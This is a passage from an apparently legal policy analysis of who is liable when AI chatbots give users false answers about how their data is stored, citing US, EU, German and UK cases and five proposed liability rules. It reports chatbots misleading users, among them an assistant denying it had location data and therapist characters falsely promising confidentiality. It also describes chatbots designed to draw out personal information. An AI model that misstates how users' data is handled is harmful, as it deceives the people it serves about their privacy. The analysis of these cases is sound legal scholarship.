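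Most of the warnings that ICLE quotes are in terms of service, and ICLE concedes that such terms cannot always cure a deceptive statement. The FTC's proposal sets a demanding standard for disclosures made there. A warning under the text box is easier to see, but "can make mistakes" suggests occasional errors across all subjects. If a provider knows that its assistant gets a third of privacy questions wrong, that wording understates the problem.

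A specific warning, given when the user asks about retention, would be far more effective than a general one. The assistant could reply that it cannot see the company's records and link to the page that gives the current retention period. This would also be a better defence, because the user would not receive the false answer.

### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A provider could argue that its model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's prompt. The argument has some force when an assistant searches the web and quotes a blogger's false statement that the provider deletes chats after 30 days, because the statement came from the blogger.

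Section 230 is a much weaker defence when the model composes the answer. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information and has no immunity for it. A company that built or deployed a model is at least partly responsible for what the model writes. Courts have barely tested this reasoning on generative AI, and Character.AI's owner did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Florida court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's death.

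Even if a court accepted the recombination argument, Section 230 might not protect a provider from claims that it misrepresented its own conduct. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), harassed teenagers and the family of one who had died sued the maker of an anonymous messaging app, alleging that it had broken its promise to unmask and ban users who harassed others. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims that the app was defectively designed, but not their claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do. Although users wrote the harassing messages, Yolo made the promise, and a false answer about retention likewise concerns the provider's own conduct.

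Section 230 would be a stronger defence if a user who created a Character.AI character had typed "everything you tell me is confidential" into its greeting. The greeting would be another person's content, and the company might well be immune for displaying it. A state would then have to base its case on answers the model generated later in the conversation, or on the company's own decisions, such as promoting the character by email.

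### Whether an answer about data is protected speech

ICLE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's group both argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot outputs because developers choose the training material and set policies for the answers, much as a search engine company decides which results to display, and because users have a right to receive the information. A statement does not lose that protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

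Character Technologies made the argument about users' rights in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wanted an explanation of why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She let most of the case continue, including a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law. Garcia had alleged, among other things, that the chatbot characters passed themselves off as real people and licensed therapists.

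The ruling is useful to states but limited, because it was one trial judge's preliminary decision and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Sayyed notes that members of the Supreme Court have treated AI as an open question, and the ACLU (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models but not others. A state would take a considerable risk if it relied on the claim that chatbot answers are not speech at all.

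A safer argument is that an answer about the provider's own service is commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading commercial speech, whereas false statements about history or politics usually get strong protection. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to defend its proposal on similar grounds, as a policy about misleading commercial statements. That defence is strained when applied to ideological bias across all of a model's answers, but it suits a false statement about how long the provider keeps data.

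A provider could reply that the central example of commercial speech is an offer to sell something, and an assistant answering a question about storage isn't selling anything. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether the speech was an advertisement, whether it referred to a specific product, and whether the speaker had an economic motive. An answer about storage clearly refers to a product, but it isn't an advertisement in the ordinary sense, and the motive is debatable when nobody at the company chose the words.

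The test that California's highest court used in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) fits better. The case concerned Nike's public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court asked whether a business was speaking to likely customers and making factual claims about its own products or operations to promote sales. It treated Nike's statements as commercial even though they were part of a public debate. An assistant's answer about data storage goes directly to a customer and involves no such debate. The sales purpose is less clear, but a company that offers an assistant to answer customers' questions does so at least partly to keep those customers.

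The answer might come in the middle of a conversation that the First Amendment plainly protects, such as one about government surveillance, but that would not necessarily keep it from being commercial speech. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), a company held parties in college dormitories to sell housewares, and the hosts also talked about subjects such as financial responsibility and running a home. The Supreme Court treated the sales pitch as commercial speech because the company could have sold housewares without giving the lessons, or given the lessons without selling housewares. An assistant can likewise discuss surveillance without misdescribing how its provider stores data.

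Whether the answer counts as commercial speech matters most for honest errors. If a court decided that it did not, the government would probably need a recognised exception for false speech, such as fraud. ICLE points out that fraud generally requires the speaker to know that the statement is false and to intend that someone rely on it. Instructing a model to tell users that nobody reads their chats, while knowing that someone does, could meet that test. An error left in place after complaints might also meet it, depending on who at the company knew, but a model's guess would not.

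The First Amendment could also limit what a court can order a provider to do. Sayyed and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's group both accept that the government has some power to compel businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information. A data retention period is a good example of such information. An order on how a company must balance warmth against accuracy when training its model would be much easier to challenge, because it would affect the assistant's answers on every subject.

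## European law: the Italian cases on DeepSeek and Replika

If a chatbot falsely tells someone in Italy that their chats are never stored, two EU laws may apply. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to tell people clearly and accurately how they use personal data. Italian authorities have used both laws against chatbot companies, and German courts have ruled on whether a chatbot's false statements count as statements by the company that runs it.

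### What the two laws require

The directive covers nearly anything a business does or says in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A misleading action gives consumers false information or deceives them in some other way. A misleading omission leaves out something they need to make an informed choice. Either must be likely to lead an average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, such as whether to buy a product, keep it or exercise a contractual right.

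A business can break this rule even if it was careful and did not intend to mislead anyone. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure wrongly stated that certain hotels were available only through the agency. The hotels had agreed to this and then broken the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a false claim could be misleading even if the agency had taken proper professional care.

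Each country chooses its own enforcers. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, can investigate and fine companies, while in Germany consumer associations and competitors usually sue in the civil courts.

The GDPR applies to the company that decides why and how to use personal data. When the company collects data from people, it must tell them what it will use the data for, its legal basis (one of six permitted grounds, such as consent or performing a contract) and how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide how long. It must be able to show that it complies. National data protection authorities can order corrections without proving fault, but the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that they can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation.

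### DeepSeek and the missing warnings

AGCM opened a case against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek on April 2, 2025. It received no response to its notice, so it published the notice in its bulletin that June. AGCM was concerned that DeepSeek did not tell users clearly enough that its models could produce inaccurate, misleading or invented information. The only warning was in English, even for users who wrote in Italian. The terms of use contained further disclaimers, but users could reach them only by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage and clicking a link, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), an opinion by Italy's communications regulator.

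According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, AGCM thought the missing information mattered because people need it to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors. AGCM treats that choice as a transactional decision.

In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), DeepSeek offered to permanently display a message in Italian below the text box, telling users to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. A second warning would follow answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance. The company would also translate its terms of use, link to them on the sign-up page and train staff in Italian consumer law.

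The other promises concerned the model. DeepSeek said it would filter unreliable text out of its training data and write question-and-answer pairs designed to reduce hallucinations. It also promised to penalise hallucinations through its reward model, which scores answers during training, and to favour authoritative sources when the model searched the web. It had 90 days to report on its progress, and the commitments have no end date.

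AGCM accepted them on December 16, 2025, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The following April, AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that it had closed this case and two similar ones. One concerned the French developer Mistral, and the other concerned NOVA AI, a service that gives users access to several chatbots. AGCM did not find an infringement in any of the three cases, so it did not decide whether leaving out such a warning is unlawful.

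The new warnings would do little for someone who asks DeepSeek what happens to their chats. That person would see the general message about inaccuracies, and the company did not list privacy among its examples of sensitive subjects. The training commitments are more promising. A question-and-answer pair stating DeepSeek's actual retention period would address the problem directly, though the company did not specifically promise to write one.

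### Replika's privacy policy

Replika, run by the US company Luka, offers a virtual companion that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked the service there. The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), assessed Replika as it was on the date of that order. The Garante found three main problems.

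- **Legal basis.** Luka's privacy policy said that it used data when this was necessary for the service, when users consented or when the law otherwise authorised it. It did not connect these grounds to particular uses, and it gave none for developing the language model.
- **Privacy information.** The policy was available only in English. It did not separate running the chats from developing the model, and it gave neither a retention period nor a way of working one out. The Garante also found it misleading about data transfers to the US and about automated decisions.
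- **Age checks.** Luka said Replika was for adults only, but it did not verify ages at sign-up or block users who said they were minors.

The published decision leaves out the fine, but a press release, Garante Privacy's *AI*, puts it at €5 million and announces a new investigation into how Luka trained the model. Luka did not respond to the formal allegations but has appealed the decision.

The missing retention period is the finding most relevant to false answers. Luka had told the Garante that it kept chat data for "a period sufficient" to give users a seamless conversation. More than two years after the first order, its policy still gave no period, so a Replika companion could not have found the right answer there if a user had asked how long Luka kept their chats.

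The finding about transfers to the US is stranger. The policy told users that they consented to the transfer and storage of their information in the US. Luka told the Garante that it collected data directly from users and stored it on US servers, but made no transfers in the GDPR's sense. Because Luka said it made no transfers, the Garante concluded that the policy was likely to mislead. Yet an ordinary user would have correctly learned from the policy that their data ended up in the US. An assistant that explains storage in everyday language could have the same problem, because it might correctly describe where data is stored but misuse a legal term.

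Neither Italian authority punished a chatbot's own statement about data. The DeepSeek case was about warnings, and the Replika case was about a written policy, legal grounds and age checks. The Garante did criticise some of Replika's replies, but as unsuitable for children.

### German rulings on chatbots' false statements

In August 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted on X that the German campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. The Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI that September (LG Hamburg, 2025).

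The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the Grok account. It also rejected the idea that readers would not take a chatbot's post as fact, because Grok described its statements as fact-based and users would therefore give them particular weight. The court explained both points in only a few sentences, and the case concerned a public post that harmed another organisation's reputation, not a private answer to a customer.

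In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case much closer to one about a chatbot's false answer on data handling. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a website chatbot that answered questions and offered appointments. Someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in later answers gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under the German law that implements the directive.

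Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace why it had given these answers. It said a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own website texts and FAQs, which did not misstate the doctors' qualifications. The FTC's cases on written promises do not resolve this situation.

The court nevertheless treated the answers as Aesthetify's own commercial practice, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit what it said. The court's main evidence of control was that, after the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court compared the chatbot with contract-writing software, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company offering it, even though no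 person decided on each document.

The court did not think Aesthetify's duty of care was relevant, because that duty concerns violations by third parties and the chatbot was not one. But it added that the company would have breached this duty too, because patients would obviously ask about qualifications, the company should have foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer, and it could easily have prevented this before launch. All three points apply at least as well to an assistant's answer about how long its provider keeps chats. The court left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

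Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court replied that many people trust computers more than humans, and that the company would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The judges cited no survey for the claim about trust, so it is open to challenge. The point about the company's choice is stronger, because a provider that offers an assistant to answer questions can't easily claim that reasonable people ignore its answers.

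Aesthetify fixed the problem quickly, but the court still issued an injunction because the company had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify also had to pay €260 towards the association's costs, plus interest and the costs of the lawsuit. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation of the injunction, so fault matters only at that later stage. The judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

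Two weeks after the Hamm hearing, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had associated a publishing company with scams, apparently by confusing it with other businesses. The court held that these were Google's own statements, partly because none of the linked pages made the connection. Google therefore could not rely on the EU's liability protection for companies that host other people's content, which plays a similar role to Section 230 in the US.

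The Munich court accepted that users might know to check an AI summary against its sources, but held that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not usually excuse whoever made it. Google's argument also undermined its case for the feature, since a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Like the Hamburg order, the ruling was a preliminary injunction protecting a third party's reputation, so it supports attribution but does not apply the directive.

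### The UK's advice to businesses

The UK is no longer bound by the directive, but its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules on misleading consumers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and require it to compensate consumers.

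The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, have people check its answers regularly and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. It warns that a business that fails to act quickly "may end up breaking the law". But it doesn't promise that a prompt correction prevents a violation, and it repeats that the business is ultimately responsible if the agent does something illegal.

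The CMA's examples concern prices, refunds and cancellation rights, not privacy. Its advice still suits questions about data storage, because a business can prepare for them in advance. But having staff read customers' conversations to check the answers would itself use customers' data. An assistant that then told customers "nobody reads your chats" would be making another false statement.

### "Your chats are never stored"

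Suppose a provider keeps chats for three years and says so in its privacy policy, but its assistant tells a user, "Your chats are never stored." Under the directive, this is false information about the provider's service. If other courts follow Hamm, the provider can't avoid responsibility for it by blaming the model or pointing to the accurate policy. The provider could still argue that the Aesthetify chatbot was different because it was helping to sell something other than itself and ended its answers by offering an appointment. But the directive also covers what a business tells customers while supplying a service.

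It is harder to show that the answer affects a transactional decision, because telling an assistant a secret is not obviously a decision about buying or keeping a product. A regulator would have a better case if the answer led the user to subscribe, to choose the assistant over a competitor's, or not to use a contractual right to delete their chats. The US test is easier to meet here because it also covers statements that affect what people do with a product.

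A data protection authority could instead rely on the GDPR, whose duty of transparency continues after a company publishes its privacy policy. The guidelines that the Garante cited extend this duty to communications with people about their rights. The authority could therefore argue that the false answer made the provider's handling of data unfair or not transparent. This argument would be strongest if the user was trying to find out what data the provider held about them, because the GDPR gives people a right to that information. If the written policy also omitted the retention period, as Luka's did, the authority could act on that omission alone, without attributing the assistant's words to anyone.

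| | EU directive | GDPR | Section 5 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | False information likely to change a transactional decision | A failure to be fair or transparent about data | A material statement likely to mislead reasonable users |
| Whether honest error is a defence | No | Not against an order to correct the problem, but a fine requires at least negligence | No, though it can prevent the FTC from recovering money |
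| Whether a first violation can lead to a fine | Yes, in Italy | Yes | Usually not |

The largest practical difference is the fine. AGCM can fine a company up to €10 million, and the maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's transparency rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, though many US states can. The European authorities also haven't proposed anything like the FTC's exclusion for hallucinations. The Hamm court described Aesthetify's false answers as hallucinations but still held the company responsible for them.

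## Five possible liability rules, tested on the same cases

Snap's chatbot denied having users' locations, therapist characters promised confidentiality, and a model trained on old text may state a retention period that its provider no longer uses. In all three cases, users get a specific claim about their own data and can't inspect the servers to check it, while the provider knows the truth or could find out.

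The cases differ in who influenced the statement, how much warning the provider had, and whether the claim had ever been true. Snap had told its model to avoid mentioning location, but there is no evidence that Character.AI told its characters to promise confidentiality. Consumer groups had published transcripts of such promises months before a second test found more. The stated retention period was correct until the provider changed the actual one. A liability rule could give these differences a lot of weight or none.

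| Rule | When the provider is liable |
|---|---|
| 1. Strict rule | Whenever its assistant makes a false data-handling statement |
| 2. Notice rule | When it knew, or should have known, that its assistant was repeatedly giving a false answer |
| 3. Design rule | Only when it designed the assistant to give the false answer, or instructed it to |
| 4. Named-claim ban | When its assistant makes a claim that a statute specifically forbids, such as that chats are confidential |
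| 5. Safe-harbour rule | As under the strict rule, unless it supplied a verified answer, tested whether the assistant gave it, and corrected errors promptly |

### How the rules apply to four cases

Suppose the provider in the retention case has just started keeping chats longer, and its assistant gives the old retention period for another week. In a fourth case, a user asks an assistant to play a spy, and the assistant says in character that every message will be destroyed within the hour. It has never told any other user this.

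| | Location denial | Confidentiality promise | Outdated retention period | Role-play error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Liable | Liable | Liable | Disputed |
| Notice rule | Disputed | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Design rule | Disputed | Disputed | Not liable | Not liable |
| Named-claim ban | Not liable | Disputed | Not liable | Not liable |
| Safe-harbour rule | Liable | Liable | Disputed | Not liable |

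Read literally, the strict rule makes the provider liable for the spy's line, because it is a false statement about the user's data. But if the rule keeps Section 5's requirement that a claim be likely to mislead reasonable users, the provider is not liable, because the user set up the game. The provider could still be liable if the user stopped playing and asked, "Seriously, do you delete this?", and the assistant stayed in character.

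Under the notice rule, Snap's liability for the location denial depends on whether it "should have known" about it. My AI gave the same denial repeatedly, but Snap could say it learned of the problem only when users complained. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), prompted by lawyers' court filings that cited invented cases, argues that AI falsehoods are a foreseeable engineering risk and not random glitches. On that view, Snap should have asked My AI about location before launching it, and would be liable from the first day.

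Germany's Federal Court of Justice imposed a narrower duty in a 2013 case that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) discuss in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a company chairman's name. The court held that the suggestions infringed his rights, but that Google had no general duty to filter them in advance. Once someone told Google about the problem, it had to act and prevent similar violations. If US courts required that kind of notice, Snap might escape liability, because it corrected My AI within days of the press coverage. But the German court limited the duty because no filter could anticipate every violation, whereas Snap could easily have anticipated that people would ask a chatbot with access to their location whether it knew where they were.

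The location denial is also disputed under the design rule. Snap could argue that an instruction not to mention something is not an instruction to lie about it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a possible answer from Ayres and Balkin, who argue that the law can use objective standards to hold people liable for AI agents that lack intentions. A court could then ask what a reasonable person would expect a model to say when a user asks directly about a subject its provider has told it to avoid.

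The confidentiality promise raises a similar problem, because Character.AI offered therapist characters but apparently never told them to promise anything. If offering a persona that predictably makes a false promise counts as design, the design rule covers many of the same cases as the notice rule. If only an explicit instruction counts, the design rule would apply to very few companies, because few would put such an instruction in writing.

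The safe-harbour rule doesn't settle the case of the outdated retention period, because "promptly" has no fixed meaning. Even a week's delay is hard to excuse if the provider chose the date of the change, but a provider facing an unexpected court order, as OpenAI did in 2025, has a better case for taking a few days. Lawmakers could treat both fairly by measuring the delay from when the provider learns of the change. Snap's quick correction of the location denial would not have qualified it for protection, because the rule also requires testing, which would have exposed the error.

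### Proposals for a duty of truthfulness

Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute argue that companies providing language models should have a new legal duty to tell the truth. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias that gradually damage shared knowledge, although nobody intended to deceive. They found only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly for particular professions and public institutions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but this doesn't help anyone judge whether its answers are true.

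Under their proposed duty, providers would have to align their models with the truth, draw on diverse and representative sources, and report publicly on how they did so. The emphasis on sources and procedure is meant to keep any single company or government from deciding what is true.

That is a serious worry for questions about history or politics, but it hardly arises when a user asks how long a company keeps chats. The provider's own records contain the answer, provided they are accurate. Drawing on diverse sources could make the answer worse, because dozens of web pages may still describe the old policy. The paper therefore supports holding providers responsible for unintended falsehoods, but its proposed standard poorly fits statements about data.

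Dickinson (2026) takes the opposite view of new legislation in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law already covers most harms from AI and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated. His examples include early elevator laws, such as a Minnesota statute that required licensed operators only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

Defamation is Dickinson's main example of old law that fits language models. A company can be liable for a false statement that nobody there meant to make, as a telephone company was in Georgia after it misprinted a repair shop's slogan in the phone book. Dickinson expects a company to be liable for a language model's false output if the output results from a defective design, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing it despite a chance to correct it. The second situation closely resembles the notice rule. But he points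 out that consumer protection statutes don't require proof of fraudulent intent, which is closer to the strict rule. So even if he is right that existing law is enough, courts would still have to choose between the notice rule and the strict rule.

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), which responds to the Oxford group's work, agrees that providers must bear some legal responsibility. It notes that courts took more than a decade to work out the liability of search engines and predicts that they will take about as long with language models. A false statement about when data is deleted is a much simpler matter than most of what those courts will face, so an agency or legislature could reasonably deal with it sooner.

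### Bills on what chatbots may claim

State chatbot legislation mostly addresses problems other than false claims about data handling. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and lists 16 enacted state laws. It sorts provisions into categories such as reminders that the user is talking to AI, age checks, therapy advice, training restrictions and advertising. It has no category for false claims about data, although an individual law could still address them.

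The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill Representative Valerie Foushee introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is the closest match to a named-claim ban. It would forbid a chatbot provider to "represent that the input data or chat log of a user is confidential". The ban has no exception for true claims and requires no proof that the provider knew the claim was false.

Even so, the bill might not reach the therapist characters. The next clause, on posing as a licensed professional, expressly covers a chatbot's "advertising, interface, or output". The confidentiality clause doesn't mention output, so a company could argue that Congress meant it to cover only the company's own statements. A state could answer that "represent" is broad enough to include what a chatbot tells users. The confidentiality promise is therefore disputed under the named-claim ban, though adding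 "output" to the clause would largely settle the dispute.

The penalties would be stronger than those for ordinary deception. The bill treats a violation as a breach of an FTC trade rule, which would let the agency seek civil penalties for a knowing first offence. State attorneys general could also sue. An injured user could claim the greater of actual losses or up to $10,000 in total for all violations of the section on misleading information. If the provider acted knowingly, a court could award up to five times as much.

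The ban is weak because it has no exception for true statements. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) says that federal health privacy law may apply when a health care provider uses a chatbot to process patients' information. Such a clinic might have a duty to keep a patient's messages confidential, yet the ban would stop it from saying so. A ban on truthful commercial statements would also be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on misleading ones. Hengesbach and Winters avoid the problem by recommending a ban on "outputs that falsely represent licensure, experience, or privacy protections". Their wording also covers false claims about location and retention, but that brings it close to a strict rule for everything an assistant says about privacy.

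Other proposals address only part of the problem. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a privacy group, highlights false claims to offer qualified medical, legal or financial advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal bill called the CHATBOT Act would ban outputs implying that a chatbot has a professional licence. Under the Illinois bill *SB3368*, a chatbot's owner "may not disclaim liability" for materially misleading or incorrect information, but only if it leads to bodily harm, which few people misled about data storage could show.

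Utah's law on mental health chatbots bars companies from sharing or selling identifiable health information, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chatbots can still promise confidentiality, but the law requires companies to keep part of that promise. This may protect users better than banning the promise would, because it also covers people who never ask about confidentiality.

The federal bill could also help people misled about training. It requires adults' affirmative consent before a provider trains on their chats, and under its definition, consent doesn't count if the provider obtained it through a "false, fraudulent, or materially misleading statement or representation". Bills before the legislatures of South Carolina, Vermont (*H.784*, 2026) and Louisiana contain the same exclusion. Suppose an assistant falsely says that no employee will ever read a user's chats, and the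 user then agrees to training. The provider may not have valid consent. The user wouldn't have to put a price on the lost privacy to object to the training, although the provider could still dispute whether the assistant's statement counts as the provider's.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

A common argument for strict liability is that it puts the cost of an error on whoever can avoid it with the least work. For a question about data, that is nearly always the provider. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined six US chatbot developers and found that each spread its rules on chat data across several documents besides its main privacy policy. If 1,000 users a day each spent ten minutes checking an assistant's answer, the checking would take about 167 hours a day. Writing and testing the correct answer might take one of the provider's employees a week,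 and only has to be done once.

Users who check can still be mistaken. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that many participants in an earlier study by Malki and colleagues misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

Giving a model the correct document doesn't completely solve the problem. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) reports a study in which people asked a model about companies' privacy policies, which the software had supplied to it. The researchers recorded five hallucinations, twelve answers that left out information and twelve that were too euphemistic. One euphemistic answer said that TikTok mainly shared data within the company and with "trusted" recipients. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes one of the hallucinations: the model claimed that PayPal underwent external audits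 of its anonymisation, which the policy did not mention. These counts are not error rates, but they suggest that a provider should supply short, checked answers to the obvious questions instead of relying on the model to summarise a long policy. They also show why a safe harbour should require testing for misleading omissions as well as inventions.

A provider's policy can be wrong too. *Tracking Conversations* measured the network traffic of chatbot services and found that three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent conversation text to a Microsoft analytics tool that their privacy policies did not disclose. An assistant that accurately repeated one of those policies could still mislead a user about who received the chat. The "verified answer" in a safe harbour would therefore have to match what the software does, and the provider is in the best position to check that.

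### Whether users rely on the answers, and what harm follows

People who distrust chatbot companies in general can still believe a specific answer about data handling, and wary users have more reason to ask. This weakens an argument providers could make, that people don't trust them with their data in the first place. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) did find consistent distrust in a survey, with respondents unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month.

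Some evidence suggests that privacy claims affect which assistant people choose. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, several participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated data protections. They relied on the company's statements, not on an answer from Claude, so the study is better evidence that privacy claims are material than that people rely on what assistants say. The participants were also discussing their mental health, and probably care more about privacy than someone asking for a recipe.

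Harm is harder to prove than reliance. Wachter and colleagues conclude that people misled by careless speech would struggle to prove fault, causation and damage, because the harm is gradual and difficult to measure. A false promise of confidentiality at least has an identifiable victim, but that person would still have to show that they would not have disclosed the information without the promise. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to draw out personal information and found that the most effective ones used reciprocal, social conversation. It also found a significant gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed. A company could use that gap to argue that its user would have disclosed the information anyway.

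These difficulties favour rules that an agency can enforce without proving individual loss, and an agency could enforce all five that way. The study also shows a gap in all five rules. A company could deliberately build a chatbot to extract secrets without saying anything false about data, and a state would have to challenge that design as an unfair practice or under a separate privacy law.

### Whether assistants would stop answering

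A strict rule could make assistants less informative. Suppose an assistant gets one in 5,000 privacy questions wrong, and a state catches every false answer and collects $5,000 for each. The expected penalty is $1 per question, which is probably more than the provider earns by answering it. To cut the expected penalty to one cent, the provider would have to reduce the error rate to one in 500,000. It would be cheaper to have the assistant reply "see our privacy policy" every time.

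Some users would be better off with that reply than with a guess, but many would never read the policy and would lose an easy way to learn about opt-outs and deletion. Real enforcement would catch far fewer errors than the example assumes, so the pressure to stay silent would be weaker. It would also be much weaker if a first violation usually led to an order to correct the answer, as it normally does under Section 5. The objection therefore applies mainly to penalties for each false answer, and less to treating the answer as deceptive.

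The notice rule creates less pressure to stay silent, because a rare error would not count as a pattern. The safe-harbour rule encourages answers most, because a provider that had supplied and tested a correct answer would not be liable for the occasional failure. A ban on the word "confidential" would discourage answers about confidentiality, since a provider might block all discussion of it, including the useful reply that a chat is not confidential.

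### The burden on small companies

A dental practice that buys a chatbot for its website has no team to test it. Under the strict rule, the practice would still be as responsible for a false answer about patient data as OpenAI would be for one from ChatGPT. The People-First Chatbot Act also defines a provider as anyone, regardless of company size, who "creates, distributes" or makes a chatbot publicly available. But it exempts software that can respond only within a narrow purpose, which might include a simple appointment bot.

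Exempting small companies from liability would be a mistake, because the patient's information is just as sensitive and three of the services in *Tracking Conversations* had undisclosed data flows of their own. Reducing the cost of complying makes more sense. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers have greater control over older, rules-based chatbots, which give prepared replies. A small company's chatbot could likewise answer questions about storage, training and sharing with a few fixed sentences. The chatbot's seller could provide a template for the dentist to fill in.

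A safe harbour could still favour large companies if it required elaborate records or outside audits. Dickinson warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and a demanding testing standard could hold back their smaller competitors. The required tests should therefore depend on how many people use the assistant and how sensitive their data is.

### The incentive not to look

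The design rule gives providers a reason not to check what their assistants say about data. A provider that never asks its assistant about data retention will have no record suggesting that it wanted the false answer, while one that tests, finds the error and postpones the correction creates evidence that it chose to leave the answer in place. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the careless speech paper, Wachter complained that current incentives focus on reducing companies' liability and maximising profit "rather than making the technology more truthful". The design rule would strengthen those incentives for answers about data.

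A notice rule that required actual knowledge would have the same flaw. The words "should have known" largely remove it, because a provider could not defend itself by saying it had never asked an obvious question. Under the strict rule, a provider could not escape liability by avoiding the test, though records of any test it did run could still make it easier for the FTC to recover money.

The safe-harbour rule encourages providers to test their assistants, but also to test them badly. A company could ask only easy questions, record a high score and claim protection when a distressed user received a false answer. The rule would need a standard for how accurate an assistant has to be. Dickinson describes a possible source for that standard, law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems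 doing the same task.

For privacy questions, this standard would compare an assistant with customer service staff as well as with other assistants. Suppose that staff answer 10% of these questions and get 2% of them wrong, while assistants answer the rest and get 0.5% wrong. If every error is equally harmful, the average is 0.65%, so a typical assistant passes. But if assistants got 10% wrong, the average would rise to 9.2%, and an assistant that misled 9% of the people who asked would still pass. As assistants answer more of the questions, the standard would increasingly compare them with one another. A fixed maximum error rate for a few basic questions would avoid this, but a regulator would have to choose the rate.

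## What truthful answers about data would require of honesty training

Providers would have to meet whatever error rate a regulator chose partly through honesty training, meaning the training, written rules and instructions that developers use to stop a model from stating falsehoods or misleading users. Most of this work is about honesty in general, but to answer questions about data handling, a model also needs current facts about the company and the user's account, which general training can't supply.

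### What developers already ask of their models

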